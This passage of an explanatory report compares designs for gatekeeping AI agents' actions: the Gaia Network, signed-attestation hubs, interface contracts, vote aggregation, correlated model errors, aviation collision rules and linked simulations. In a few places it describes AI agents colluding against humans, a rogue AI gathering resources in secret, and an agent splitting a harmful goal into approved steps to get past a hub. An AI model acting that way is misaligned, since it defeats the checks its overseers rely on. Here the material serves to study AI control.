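They also think Gaia would fit existing institutions. Financial regulators already tell banks to change how they model risk, and some decision engines could have a similar role. By contrast, they find it unclear who would be responsible for carrying out the Open Agency Architecture's plans, what legal status the plans would have, and whether the result would be a planned economy.

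Incentives are another reason to use many local models. Farmers and companies would join because better predictions help them make money, and safety checks would reuse models built for other purposes. Leventov and Kaufmann doubt that a scientific collaboration like CERN could grow a thousandfold to build a central model. But commercial incentives produce only models that someone will pay for, and the town may not be able to afford a model of its wells.

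The designers would accept less formality to start sooner. Gaia would begin with ordinary probability distributions, which existing software can handle, and could adopt Dalrymple's ranges of probabilities later. A gatekeeper built on it would therefore estimate risk, not produce a proof. Leventov and Kaufmann consider formal guarantees valuable where possible, but warn that guarantees based on oversimplified models create false certainty. They add that even an unfinished network would make economic activity more transparent and leave a rogue AI fewer ways to gather resources in secret.

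Gaia's designers acknowledge that the danger of AI agents colluding against humans may be worse in their design. Open competition would reward people for making Gaia agents more capable and more general, and highly general agents might learn to collude. How to prevent this is still a research problem.

### The Fangorn pilot and doubts about adoption

Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023. Each node represented one piece of land. It selected a suitable model and data sources, estimated the model's parameters, predicted the future state of the land and, where the model allowed, recommended ways to improve it. It then shared its estimates with other nodes.

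The company worked with several organisations, including Savimbo, which manages community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia. The team used GPT-4 to turn expert knowledge, scientific papers and field reports into a probabilistic model. The model combined the projects' own reports with public satellite data to assess each project's environmental performance and help donors and buyers of environmental credits decide what to fund.

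One commenter on *Gaia Network* had trouble seeing what the network would add. The designers had listed tools such as agents for managing investments or energy use, but the commenter pointed out that people can already build all of these without Gaia. After trying to read everything the designers had linked, the commenter could not think of a specific person with a specific problem that Gaia would solve, and asked for one such story.

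Kaufmann answered with Digital Gaia's experience. Farmers want to prove their environmental results to donors and credit buyers, but existing measurement tools are closed, so a buyer cannot check why a tool assumed a certain amount of carbon in the soil. According to Kaufmann, the pilot showed that farmers benefit from the first day and that their shared estimates then improve the models for others. He said users kept calling to ask for a finished product.

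The users' interest is evidence of demand, but it is weak evidence that Fangorn's predictions were right. The pilot also did not involve blocking an AI system's actions. Kaufmann said the team had not fully implemented or validated two parts of the design: the economic system and the *trust models*, which estimate how reliable each contributor is. He thought a small, controlled pilot could do without them but a large open network would need them. A gatekeeper would especially need the trust models, because someone who wants an action approved has a reason to supply misleading estimates. Even in Fangorn, the projects supplied some of the data used to judge them.

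Agustín Covarrubias, commenting on the *Illustrated Primer*, doubted that the network would attract more than a few niche users. He wrote that most scientists barely know Bayesian methods and would have little reason to change how they work for a network that was not yet useful. He also asked why companies building advanced AI would submit to it. One of the designers agreed that the chances of overall success were low, but argued that the Open Agency Architecture was even more ambitious and that every safety proposal has to get companies to take part. Covarrubias said that a convincing working version could answer some of his doubts.

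### Signed facts instead of predictions

Salfeld-Nebgen starts from the way institutions already control powerful people. Before a doctor can prescribe, the rules require certain facts to be true, such as that the doctor has a valid licence, and a separate authority vouches for each fact. Nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning before each prescription.

Under the proposal, an AI agent can plan freely but cannot carry out designated high-risk actions by itself. It must first collect *attestations*, which are signed statements by a party that a particular fact holds, valid for a particular action and time. The process has four steps.

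1. The agent tells a central hub which action it intends to take. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the attestations it requires.
2. The agent takes the identifier to each source on the list. The source checks one condition and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent brings the attestations back. The hub checks that every signature is genuine, that each attestation belongs to this request, that none has expired and that none is missing.
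4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the signed facts. If the policy permits the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and it records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

The agent carries the evidence but cannot forge it, because it lacks the sources' signing keys. The identifier stops the agent from reusing an attestation from another request. Since the policy is fixed, an outsider with the same facts can repeat the decision and check that the hub followed its own rules.

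### A prescription, step by step

One of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples is an AI agent that prescribes medicine. Suppose the agent decides that a 54-year-old patient, recently transferred from another hospital, needs a controlled painkiller. It declares its intent to prescribe one and collects the attestations. The hub then applies the policy.

| Source | Facts in this case | What the policy requires | Result |
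|---|---|---|---|
| Health record system | The patient is 54 and has transferred | The patient is at least 18 | Pass |
| Drug-interaction service | There is no known interaction, and the drug is controlled | The interaction check is clear | Pass |
| US drug licence register | The licence is valid and covers this class of drug | The licence is valid and, for a controlled drug, covers its class | Pass |
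| The hub's receipts for earlier actions | There is no receipt for a release of records | For a transferred patient, the release of medical records has taken place | Fail |

The hub refuses, so the agent has to request the release of the patient's records. This is also a governed action with its own required evidence. Once the release is complete, the hub signs a receipt that the agent can use to satisfy the last condition.

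The policy can still approve a dangerous prescription if the agent obtained the interaction check before the old hospital released its records. If the check has not expired, all four conditions pass, even if the new records list a medicine that reacts badly with the painkiller. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that the hub checks whether the required conditions hold but does not control the order of the steps that led to them. An organisation needs additional rules where the order matters.

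The hub doesn't predict anything in this example. The drug-interaction service has a small world model, or at least a list of harmful combinations that someone derived from one, but the hub receives only the service's answer. The policy's author did the rest of the causal reasoning in advance by deciding which facts make a prescription safe enough, so the policy has no condition to stop a harm that the author did not think of.

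The checks could also use more elaborate models. The agent can run approved code, such as a dosage calculation, and submit a cryptographic proof that it ran the code correctly. A grid operator could use the same method to supply the result of a simulation without revealing all its data. The proof would show that the approved simulation produced the result, but the operator would still be responsible for the simulation's accuracy.

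### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed statement can still be false, because the signature only shows who made it. If the licence register contains a mistake or someone steals its signing key, the hub will accept a false statement as readily as a true one. Salfeld-Nebgen therefore treats the sources' honesty and security as assumptions on which the whole design depends.

A fact can also change after a source signs it. Security engineers call this the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. A minute after the check, a regulator might revoke the doctor's licence, or a nurse might give the patient another drug. The expiry time limits how long this gap can last but cannot eliminate it.

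How much this matters depends on how fast the fact changes. If a fact changes at random, on average once in a period T, the chance that it has changed by a time t after the check is 1 − e^(−t/T). Suppose a hospital patient's list of medicines changes once every two days on average. An attestation about the list has about a 0.2% chance of being out of date after five minutes and a 39% chance after a day. For a licence that regulators revoke on average once in a hundred years, the chance after a day is about 0.003%. The licence register can reasonably sign statements that are valid for a day, while the health record system should use a much shorter period. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests checking again immediately before the action.

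The Gaia Network has the same gap, but it is harder to see. Updates take time to spread between agents, so a decision engine may use an estimate that another agent has already corrected. An expiry time at least forces someone to check again.

An agent can also divide a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate. For example, it could obtain a large quantity of a controlled drug through many ordinary prescriptions, each with valid evidence. The hub cannot detect the agent's actual goal. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor writing a correct prescription for an improper purpose, and recommends that humans review unusual patterns.

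Collecting the evidence also takes time and money, so the method suits a limited number of high-stakes actions. Organisations have to choose these actions, and the hub does not check any others.

### Where central control remains

Salfeld-Nebgen describes the design as distributing trust among independent sources. It does so for facts, since the hub cannot forge another party's signature, but the hub's operator still has a great deal of power. The operator controls the list of public keys that determines which sources count, and sets which attestations an action needs and what the policy requires of them. The operator could remove the interaction check from the policy and so allow dangerous prescriptions without forging anything. Auditors could discover the change from the log, though perhaps only after patients had taken the drugs.

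Control in the Gaia Network is less concentrated because each agent chooses its own models and weights. But a gatekeeper needs one verdict, so someone would have to decide which decision engine's answer counts and who sets its safety limits. The designers hope to borrow methods for this from other projects on collective decision-making.

The two designs also differ on the four choices that the phrase "central or federated" covers.

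| Choice | Gaia Network | Institutional attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Who maintains the models? | Each participant maintains its own, and others can publish rivals | Each source maintains its own records or model, and the hub's operator maintains the policy |
| What language do they share? | Common names for quantities, probabilistic models, and translations where needed | A common format for signed facts |
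| Does the check use a merged model? | No, but agents pool their estimates and a decision engine can simulate across models | No, the hub collects separate answers |
| What happens when models disagree? | Each agent weights them by its own judgement of their quality | The policy decides, and an unmet condition blocks the action |

A common format for signed facts is much easier to agree on than a common way of describing causes. A hospital can sign a statement that a patient is 54 without changing how it models anything. But with only signed facts, the hub could not have detected that a crop that needs more water endangers the town's wells, unless the policy's author had already thought of asking the water authority. A decision engine could find such an effect by itself if the models were linked.

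Sources rarely disagree in the hub, because the policy usually names one source for each fact. If two sources supply the same kind of fact, the hub keeps and labels both answers, and the policy's author has to say which one counts or require both. If a fact has only one source and that source is wrong, no other source can contradict it.

Each required source can also block an action by mistake. Suppose each one wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others. With three sources, as in the prescribing example, the hub would block about 6% of harmless actions. With twenty, it would block about a third.

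## When separate approvals add up to a harmful result

Requiring approval from many sources makes wrongful refusals more common. It can also let harmful actions through, because every source can be right about its own part while the combined result does harm.

### Two safe additions to one power line

Suppose a power line carries 70 megawatts (MW) and can safely carry 100. Two companies, North and South, share the line, and each has its own model of it. Each company's AI system proposes connecting a new 20 MW load at the same moment, and each company's gatekeeper approves because its model predicts a total of 90 MW. As with the data centre and the bus depot that shared a transformer, the combined load is too much, and the line overheats at 110 MW.

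Both models have correct equations and measurements, but both rely on the unstated assumption that nobody else is about to add load. Giving each company a veto over the other's proposal would not help, because all four checks would compare 90 with 100 and pass.

An *interface contract* makes the hidden assumption explicit by stating what one model may assume about its neighbours and what it guarantees to them. The line has 30 MW to spare, so the contract could give each company 15 MW. North guarantees to add no more than 15 MW and may assume the same of South. The line then never carries more than 100 MW, whatever order the companies act in, and neither company has to reveal its plans.

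This independence wastes capacity. If North needs 20 MW and South needs only 5, the line could carry both loads, but the contract bars North from drawing 20 MW.

| North wants | South wants | Line would carry | Separate checks | Contract for 15 MW each | One check on both proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 20 MW | 110 MW | Approve both | Blocks both | Approves only one |
| 20 MW | 5 MW | 95 MW | Approve both | Blocks North | Approves both |
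| 15 MW | 15 MW | 100 MW | Approve both | Approves both | Approves both |

The waste tends to grow with the number of parties. With ten companies, each would get 3 MW, and a company that needed 4 MW would have to wait even if the other nine needed no power.

South could transfer 5 MW of its allowance to North. Both gatekeepers would need to see the transfer before North connects anything, so someone has to keep a register of allowances. Someone also has to update the figures of 70 and 100, since the allowances depend on them. A federated arrangement therefore needs a small central record here, though one far simpler than a model of both companies.

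### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists have a general method for problems of this kind, called *assume–guarantee reasoning*, which checks a large system one component at a time. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, credit it to Amir Pnueli, who proposed it in the 1980s. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour, and the guarantee has to hold only while the assumption does.

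For a component whose state is s and whose input is i, the verifier proves two statements:

safe(s) and assumption(i) ⇒ safe(next state)

safe(s) ⇒ guarantee(output)

The first means that a component in a safe state stays safe as long as its surroundings behave as assumed. The second means that a component in a safe state meets its guarantee to its neighbours. The verifier must then check that the components' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption.

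North and South can rely on each other's guarantees without circular reasoning because each company's guarantee depends only on that company's present state. If both companies start in a safe state, both guarantees hold, and so do the assumptions that rely on them. Both companies are therefore still safe at the next step, and the same argument applies to each later step.

The check on connections would have caught the overload. Suppose North guarantees to add at most 20 MW and assumes that everything else on the line totals at most 80 MW, and South does the same. Each contract makes sense by itself. But South's 20 MW and the existing 70 MW total 90 MW, which is more than North assumes. The check therefore fails before anyone connects a load. With allowances of 15 MW, each company assumes at most 85 MW from everything else. The existing 70 MW plus the other company's 15 MW is 85 MW, so the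 check passes.

*Pacti* (2023) describes an operation on such contracts called the quotient, which derives what the missing part of a system must guarantee from the requirement for the whole system and the contract of the part already built. If the line already carries 70 MW and North has a contract for 20, the quotient limits a newcomer to 10. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) proves a combination safe by finding a "bridge formula", a single statement that serves as one component's guarantee and the other's assumption.

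Contracts suit federated models because whoever checks the connections needs to see nothing else. A company can keep its model private and supply a proof that the model meets its contract. However, the check would miss any connection that nobody has written down, such as the one between the farm's pumping and the town's wells.

### Combining certificates of stability

A limit on load is easy to divide because loads add up. A stability requirement is harder to divide because two machines that each settle down after a disturbance may keep disturbing each other once connected.

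The usual certificate of stability is a Lyapunov function, the energy-like number that must keep falling as a system runs. A machine connected to others receives a stream of inputs, so its certificate has to let the energy rise by a limited amount in response. Suppose two machines have energies E₁ and E₂. Each loses energy at a rate equal to its current energy and gains at most c times the energy of the other:

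rate of change of E₁ ≤ −E₁ + c × E₂

rate of change of E₂ ≤ −E₂ + c × E₁

Adding the two lines gives a limit for the pair:

rate of change of (E₁ + E₂) ≤ −(1 − c) × (E₁ + E₂)

If c is 0.4, the total falls at least 60% as fast as each machine would lose energy alone, so the pair settles down. If c is 1.2, the limit allows the total to grow, even though each machine still has a valid certificate.

Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funds, prove a much more general version that also covers nonlinear systems. In their framework, each connection needs its own certificate, which includes a quantity called slack. In the example, the slack is the part of the machines' natural damping that the connection uses up, which equals c times the energy. Slacks add when connections are combined, and the whole system keeps its certificate only if enough damping remains, which here requires c to be below 1.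 The assumption about the outside world must also concern only the inputs that come from outside.

Approving each plant as stable therefore does not show that the connected system is stable. Someone also has to certify the connections and track how much damping they use. A new link between two certified plants can require a new check even if neither plant has changed.

Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work. Ammann lists "a library of composability results" among the things ARIA's programme aims to deliver, and Capucci and Myers's work is an early contribution of that kind. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) takes a more applied approach, finding a separate Lyapunov function and controller for each subsystem. If every function meets a condition on its subsystem's inputs, the functions together certify the whole network. Engineers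 can also reuse certificates from a small network in a larger one built from the same blocks.

### When majorities contradict each other

Contracts deal with models that describe different things. A different problem arises when several models judge the same action and disagree.

Suppose an action is safe only if a power line stays within its limit (P) and a hospital's backup generator works (Q). Three models assess both conditions.

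| | P holds | Q holds | Both hold, so the action is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model's outputs are consistent, but most models rate P true, most rate Q true, and most rate "P and Q" false. A gatekeeper that takes a vote on each condition will approve the action, and one that takes a vote on the action itself will block it. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. On a panel of three, two judges may find that a contract was valid and two may find that the defendant broke its terms, while only one finds both and would hold the defendant liable.

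A better voting rule will not remove the problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proved that no rule can satisfy the following three conditions and always give a rational collective verdict.

- **Universal domain:** The rule accepts any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
- **Anonymity:** It makes no difference which member holds which opinion.
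- **Systematicity:** The rule treats every proposition alike, and its verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' opinions about that proposition.

A set of judgments is rational here if it answers every question, never includes both a statement and its negation, and includes everything that follows logically from its contents. The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that has to judge P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q".

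The table contains most of the proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, the verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many models support it. P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because a rule that rejects "not both" has to accept "both", which implies P.

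A gatekeeper therefore has to give something up. One option is to drop systematicity by having its models vote only on the conditions and deriving the conclusion from the results. The gatekeeper could then approve an action that every one of its models considers unsafe. List and Pettit illustrate the problem with three workers deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three workers think the purchase is wrong.

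Another option is to drop anonymity and give a particular member authority. The attestation hub does this when its policy names one source for each fact. This approach suits federated models because the grid operator knows about the line and the hospital knows about its generator, so neither needs to vote on the other's equipment.

List and Pettit also consider groups whose members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. If such a group has an odd number of members, majority voting always gives a consistent result, which matches the opinions of the middle member. Models that differ only in how cautious they are might line up this way, but models that know about different things probably won't.

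The remaining practical option is to let the group leave questions open. If the group has k propositions to decide, it never contradicts itself when it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. The example has three propositions (P, Q and "both"), so the threshold is more than two thirds, and all three models must support a proposition for the group to accept it. None has that much support, so the group reaches no verdict. List and Pettit warn that such a group would often be unable to get anything done. This is less of a problem for a gatekeeper than for a committee, because a gatekeeper can treat the lack of a verdict as a refusal.

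The theorem concerns yes-or-no judgements, so a gatekeeper can avoid it by combining probabilities. If the three models are certain of their answers and the gatekeeper averages them, P and Q each have a probability of two thirds and both together have one third, which is consistent. The contradiction comes back if the gatekeeper accepts every proposition with a probability above 60%, because it would accept P and Q but not their combination. It is safer to keep the probabilities until the end and apply a single threshold to the risk of the whole action.

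### Vetoes and shared mistakes

A gatekeeper that votes on the whole action still needs a rule for how many approvals to require. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly block 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve, a harmful action gets through only when all three miss it, with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. A safe action gets through only when none of them blocks it, with probability 0.95³, or about 86%.

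| Rule | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |

The majority rule stops more harmful actions than a single checker and blocks fewer safe ones. Whether to require unanimity instead depends on how common and how serious the harms are. Among 10,000 proposed actions of which 100 are harmful, moving from a majority to unanimity would stop about 2.7 more harmful actions and block about 1,340 more safe ones. Blocking that many safe actions is justified if the harm is a blackout, but not if it is a misfiled document.

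All these figures assume that the checkers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 1% of harmful actions are of a kind that none of the three checkers can recognise. Each checker still misses 10% overall, and their other mistakes remain independent. The unanimous rule now lets through 1.1% of harmful actions, about eleven times as many as before.

| Harmful actions that no checker can recognise | Harmful actions approved under unanimity |
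|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

Adding more checkers with the same blind spot cannot bring the figure below the size of the blind spot.

Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

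Two models more often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong if they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same architecture. But using different suppliers did not guarantee independence. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The models in the study are now old, but this pattern gives no reason to expect better models to be more independent.

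A veto's value depends on how often all the checkers are wrong at once. The 60% figure measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer, so it cannot be used directly in the veto calculation. If checkers output only "safe" or "unsafe", two that are wrong about the same action always give the same answer. To estimate the value of a veto, a gatekeeper's operator would have to test the checkers on the same set of known harms and count the harms that every checker misses.

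Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring a joint rate in a simulation of hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The difference overstates the models' shared error, because some of it must come from models correctly agreeing that an applicant is weak, but it shows that decisions made separately by 20 firms can be far from independent.

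The researchers also used some models to grade others. The graders scored less accurate models too highly, because a grader that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. This is a direct problem for plans in which one AI system checks another. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, also name correlated failure as a drawback of organising several agents to work together.

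Separate ownership is therefore weak evidence of independence. Fangorn's designers, for example, used GPT-4 to write its model. If a thousand organisations all built their models with the same AI system, the models could have a thousand maintainers and one common coverage gap. A physical simulation, a language model and a human expert are more likely to make different mistakes than three language models are. (A maintainer that lies to get an action approved is a separate danger, which independence alone does not remove.)

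### When blocking is not a safe option

A veto works only if doing nothing is safe. Two aircraft on a collision course cannot wait while their checkers resolve a disagreement, so they need a rule about which instruction to follow.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both while guiding a third aircraft from a different screen. Each jet carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their devices communicate and give opposite instructions, so that one climbs and the other descends.

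The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the American aviation regulator, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
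| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller is busy with the third aircraft |
| 5 | The Tupolev's copilot points out again that TCAS says to climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The FAA concludes that the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS.

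Each crew was doing what its airline had trained it to do. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator told its pilots to obey TCAS even when the controller's instructions conflicted with it. The manufacturer's guide was ambiguous because it described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also included an instruction to follow TCAS when the two conflicted. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, lists these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes, along with the controller's late response and the practice of leaving one person on duty at night.

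A near miss in January 2001 had already shown this danger. The crew of a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. The other aircraft followed its own TCAS instruction and also descended. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the evasive manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

A neighbouring control centre also detected the danger at Überlingen. According to the BFU, an automatic alert reached a controller in Karlsruhe about two minutes before the collision. He tried to warn Zurich, but its main telephone system was down for maintenance and the backup did not work. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside his own area. A federated gatekeeper could fail in the same way if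 a model that predicts harm has no way to stop the action.

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its procedures accordingly from November 2003. The current British rule, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, forbids pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the one TCAS indicates. Once they report a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until they report that the conflict is over. The controller also stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre, and resumes that responsibility at a defined point.

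So aviation leaves the central controller in charge of ordinary traffic but gives priority to devices on the aircraft in the last few seconds before a possible collision. One reason is that TCAS issues an instruction only after the usual safeguards have failed, when there may be no time to consult anyone. The devices also share a common design and coordinate with each other, so each aircraft is not deciding alone. Two systems designed independently, each selecting the maneuver that seemed best for its own aircraft, could both have issued instructions to descend.

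Pilots often fail to follow the rule. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to see how crews respond to TCAS. Their summary of the research, *What's Going On Up There?*, reports that crews followed only 38% of the instructions. Compliance was much higher when measured 12 seconds after the instruction, but crews still flew almost a third incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), adds that in 34% of cases the aircraft moved in the opposite direction. A gatekeeper that controls the machinery directly could apply a priority rule without depending on anyone's reactions under stress, if every maintainer has installed the same rule.

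## Running separately built simulations together

A gatekeeper that follows an action's effects from a power grid into a hospital has to run two organisations' models together. Armed forces have worked on this problem since the 1980s, when the American SIMNET project linked separate training simulators so that their crews could fight on one virtual battlefield. *Distributed Simulation Systems* (Fujimoto, 2003) also describes civilian uses, such as linking simulations of transport, electricity, communications and the economy to estimate the damage from a disaster.

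### A federation under the High Level Architecture

The US Department of Defense approved the High Level Architecture (HLA) as the standard for all its simulations in 1996. According to Dahmann, Fujimoto and Weatherly's *The Department of Defense High Level Architecture*, the design is based on the premise that no single simulation can satisfy every use and every user. Owners therefore keep their own simulations and follow the standard's rules for exchanging data between them. A group of simulations linked under these rules is called a *federation*. Its members can include interfaces to real equipment and flight simulators with human crews.

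Suppose a grid operator and a hospital link their simulations to study a storm. They first write a shared vocabulary, the *federation object model*, which lists the objects that more than one simulation needs and the attributes of each. It might list substations with their voltage, and backup generators with their output and fuel level. The hospital can leave out its wards and patients, because the vocabulary covers only what the simulations exchange.

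Software called the *run-time infrastructure* carries all data exchanged between the simulations. The hospital's simulation subscribes to the voltage at its substation, and the infrastructure delivers each new value. The infrastructure contains no model of the grid or the hospital and does not interpret the values it carries. Dahmann, Fujimoto and Weatherly give the example of a tank simulator that needs updates only about tanks within sight. The infrastructure cannot determine which tanks those are, so the members have to agree on how to filter the updates.

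HLA also gives each attribute one owner at a time, and only the owner may update it. The grid operator's simulation owns the substation's voltage, so the hospital's simulation cannot replace it with a different figure. Ownership can move during a run. If the grid operator takes control of the hospital's generator in an emergency, its simulation can take ownership of the generator's output while the hospital's simulation keeps the fuel level. Single ownership stops two members from publishing contradictory values for the same attribute, but the owner's value can still be wrong.

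The current edition of the standard is IEEE 1516-2025, or HLA 4, which supersedes the 2010 edition. IEEE (2025) published the rules in May 2025, and its specification of the run-time interface followed in August. In *HLA 4 Approved by IEEE* (2025), SISO, which develops the standard, lists better security among the improvements. According to Möller and Karl's *Security in Simulation*, the previous edition had no standard way to control which simulations could join a federation, whereas HLA 4 can require a password or a digital certificate. A gatekeeper would need at least this much protection, although an authorised member could still send false data.

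### Keeping events in order

Each member has its own simulated clock, and some may be ahead of others. Suppose the hospital's simulation has reached minute 12 when a message arrives about a power cut at minute 10. It has already simulated two minutes of surgery with the power on, and anything it sent to other members during those minutes may be wrong.

*Time management* deals with this problem. Under the cautious version, which engineers call conservative, a member may advance only to the earliest time at which another member could still send it an event. To make this time calculable, each member guarantees a minimum gap, its *lookahead*, between its current time and the time of any event it will send from then on. The limit for a member C is:

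safe time for C = the smallest value of (current time + lookahead) among the members that can send events to C

| Member | Current time | Lookahead | Earliest event it could still send |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 8 |

C may safely advance to 8. It then has to wait for B, however far ahead A is. (A can be ahead of B in this example because it is a weather simulation and takes no input from the others.)

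A member's lookahead comes from facts about the thing it simulates. If a repair crew needs at least 30 minutes to reach a fault, a simulation of the crews can announce every arrival at least 30 minutes ahead, and other members can run for that long without waiting. Short lookaheads slow the simulation down. Fujimoto describes two members waiting at time 100, each with a lookahead of 1, when the next event is at 200. If they can only send each other guarantees for 101, 102 and so on, they exchange about a hundred messages before reaching that event. HLA avoids this by also accepting conditional guarantees, such as a guarantee to send nothing before 200 unless another event arrives first.

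A member requests an advance to a certain time, and the run-time infrastructure grants it when the other members' guarantees allow. NASA uses this method for simulations that combine software with real hardware for space systems under development. *A Discussion of Time Management Concepts and Time Constraint Equations*, by NASA engineers Crues and Dexter, nevertheless calls time management one of HLA's least understood and least used services. The paper also points out that a federation runs only as fast as the slowest member the others must wait for. In a gatekeeper, any such member could block a check by never requesting its next advance.

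The waiting makes results repeatable. Fujimoto explains that if every member processes events in time order, the federation produces the same result as a single computer processing them all in sequence (leaving aside events with identical times). An auditor could therefore rerun a disputed check.

Time management would also help with the two companies that each wanted to add 20 megawatts to a shared power line. If both proposals entered one simulation as events, the earlier one would take the line to 90 megawatts and the later one to 110, over the limit. Without time management, the company whose message travelled faster might get the capacity. Such errors are often acceptable in training exercises because participants do not notice them, but they should not be acceptable when checking a real action.

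### Running ahead and rolling back

Waiting wastes time when the events turn out not to affect each other. *Optimistic* methods let each member run ahead and correct its mistakes later. Under the best-known method, Time Warp, the hospital's simulation saves copies of its state as it runs. When the message about the power cut at minute 10 arrives late, the simulation restores a copy from before minute 10 and continues from there. It also sends an *anti-message* for each message it should not have sent. The anti-message cancels the original, and if the recipient has already processed the original, it rolls back too.

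According to Fujimoto, neither conservative nor optimistic methods are always faster. Conservative methods are usually better when members have long lookaheads that are easy to program. Optimistic methods need more memory and more complicated software.

Some operations, such as sending output to a user, cannot be rolled back. Time Warp holds them until *global virtual time* has passed them. Global virtual time is the earliest point to which any member might still have to roll back, so everything before it is final.

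A real action is an output of this kind. A gatekeeper's models can run ahead and correct themselves freely while the action is still a proposal, but the gatekeeper should release the action only after global virtual time has passed the end of the period being checked. Otherwise, a late message could reverse the gatekeeper's verdict after an AI agent has already shut down the hospital's generator.

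### Errors between exchanges

Unlike a power cut, which happens at a definite time, voltages and speeds change continuously. Engineers often simulate these continuous changes with *co-simulation*, in which each physical model runs alone for a short interval, the communication step, before the models exchange values. During the step, each model has to approximate the changing values it would get from the others. *Energy Conservation and Coupling Error Reduction in Non-Iterative Co-Simulations* (2016) notes that engineers often hold these values constant.

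This can make a harmless system appear unstable. *Convergence of explicitly coupled Simulation Tools (Cosimulations)* (2017) splits a weight on a spring into two simulations. One calculates the weight's velocity from the spring's force, and the other calculates the force from the velocity. The example has no friction, so the weight should keep swinging with the same energy, but in the co-simulation it gains energy. The paper repeatedly halves the communication step from 0.2, but finds no step at which the simulation is stable if the inputs stay constant between exchanges.

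A short calculation explains the result. Take a mass and a spring stiffness of 1, and let x be the weight's position, v its velocity and H the communication step. Each simulation uses the other's last value for the whole step:

new x = x + H × v

new v = v − H × x

The energy is proportional to x² + v². Squaring both lines and adding them gives:

(new x)² + (new v)² = (1 + H²) × (x² + v²)

The energy therefore grows at every exchange, no matter how small H is. After 10 units of time, or about one and a half swings, the simulated energy is as follows.

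| Communication step | Number of exchanges | Energy (the correct value is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 7.11 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.70 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 1.28 |

A smaller step only delays the problem. With a step of 0.025, the energy is about 12 times too high after 100 units of time. The survey *Co-simulation* (2017) points out that shrinking the step also slows the computation and lets rounding errors build up, so engineers cannot keep doing it.

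Neither half of the simulation contains a mistake. According to the survey, researchers commonly study this kind of instability by assuming that each simulation is exact, so the connection is the only source of error. Validating each owner's model separately would not reveal the instability.

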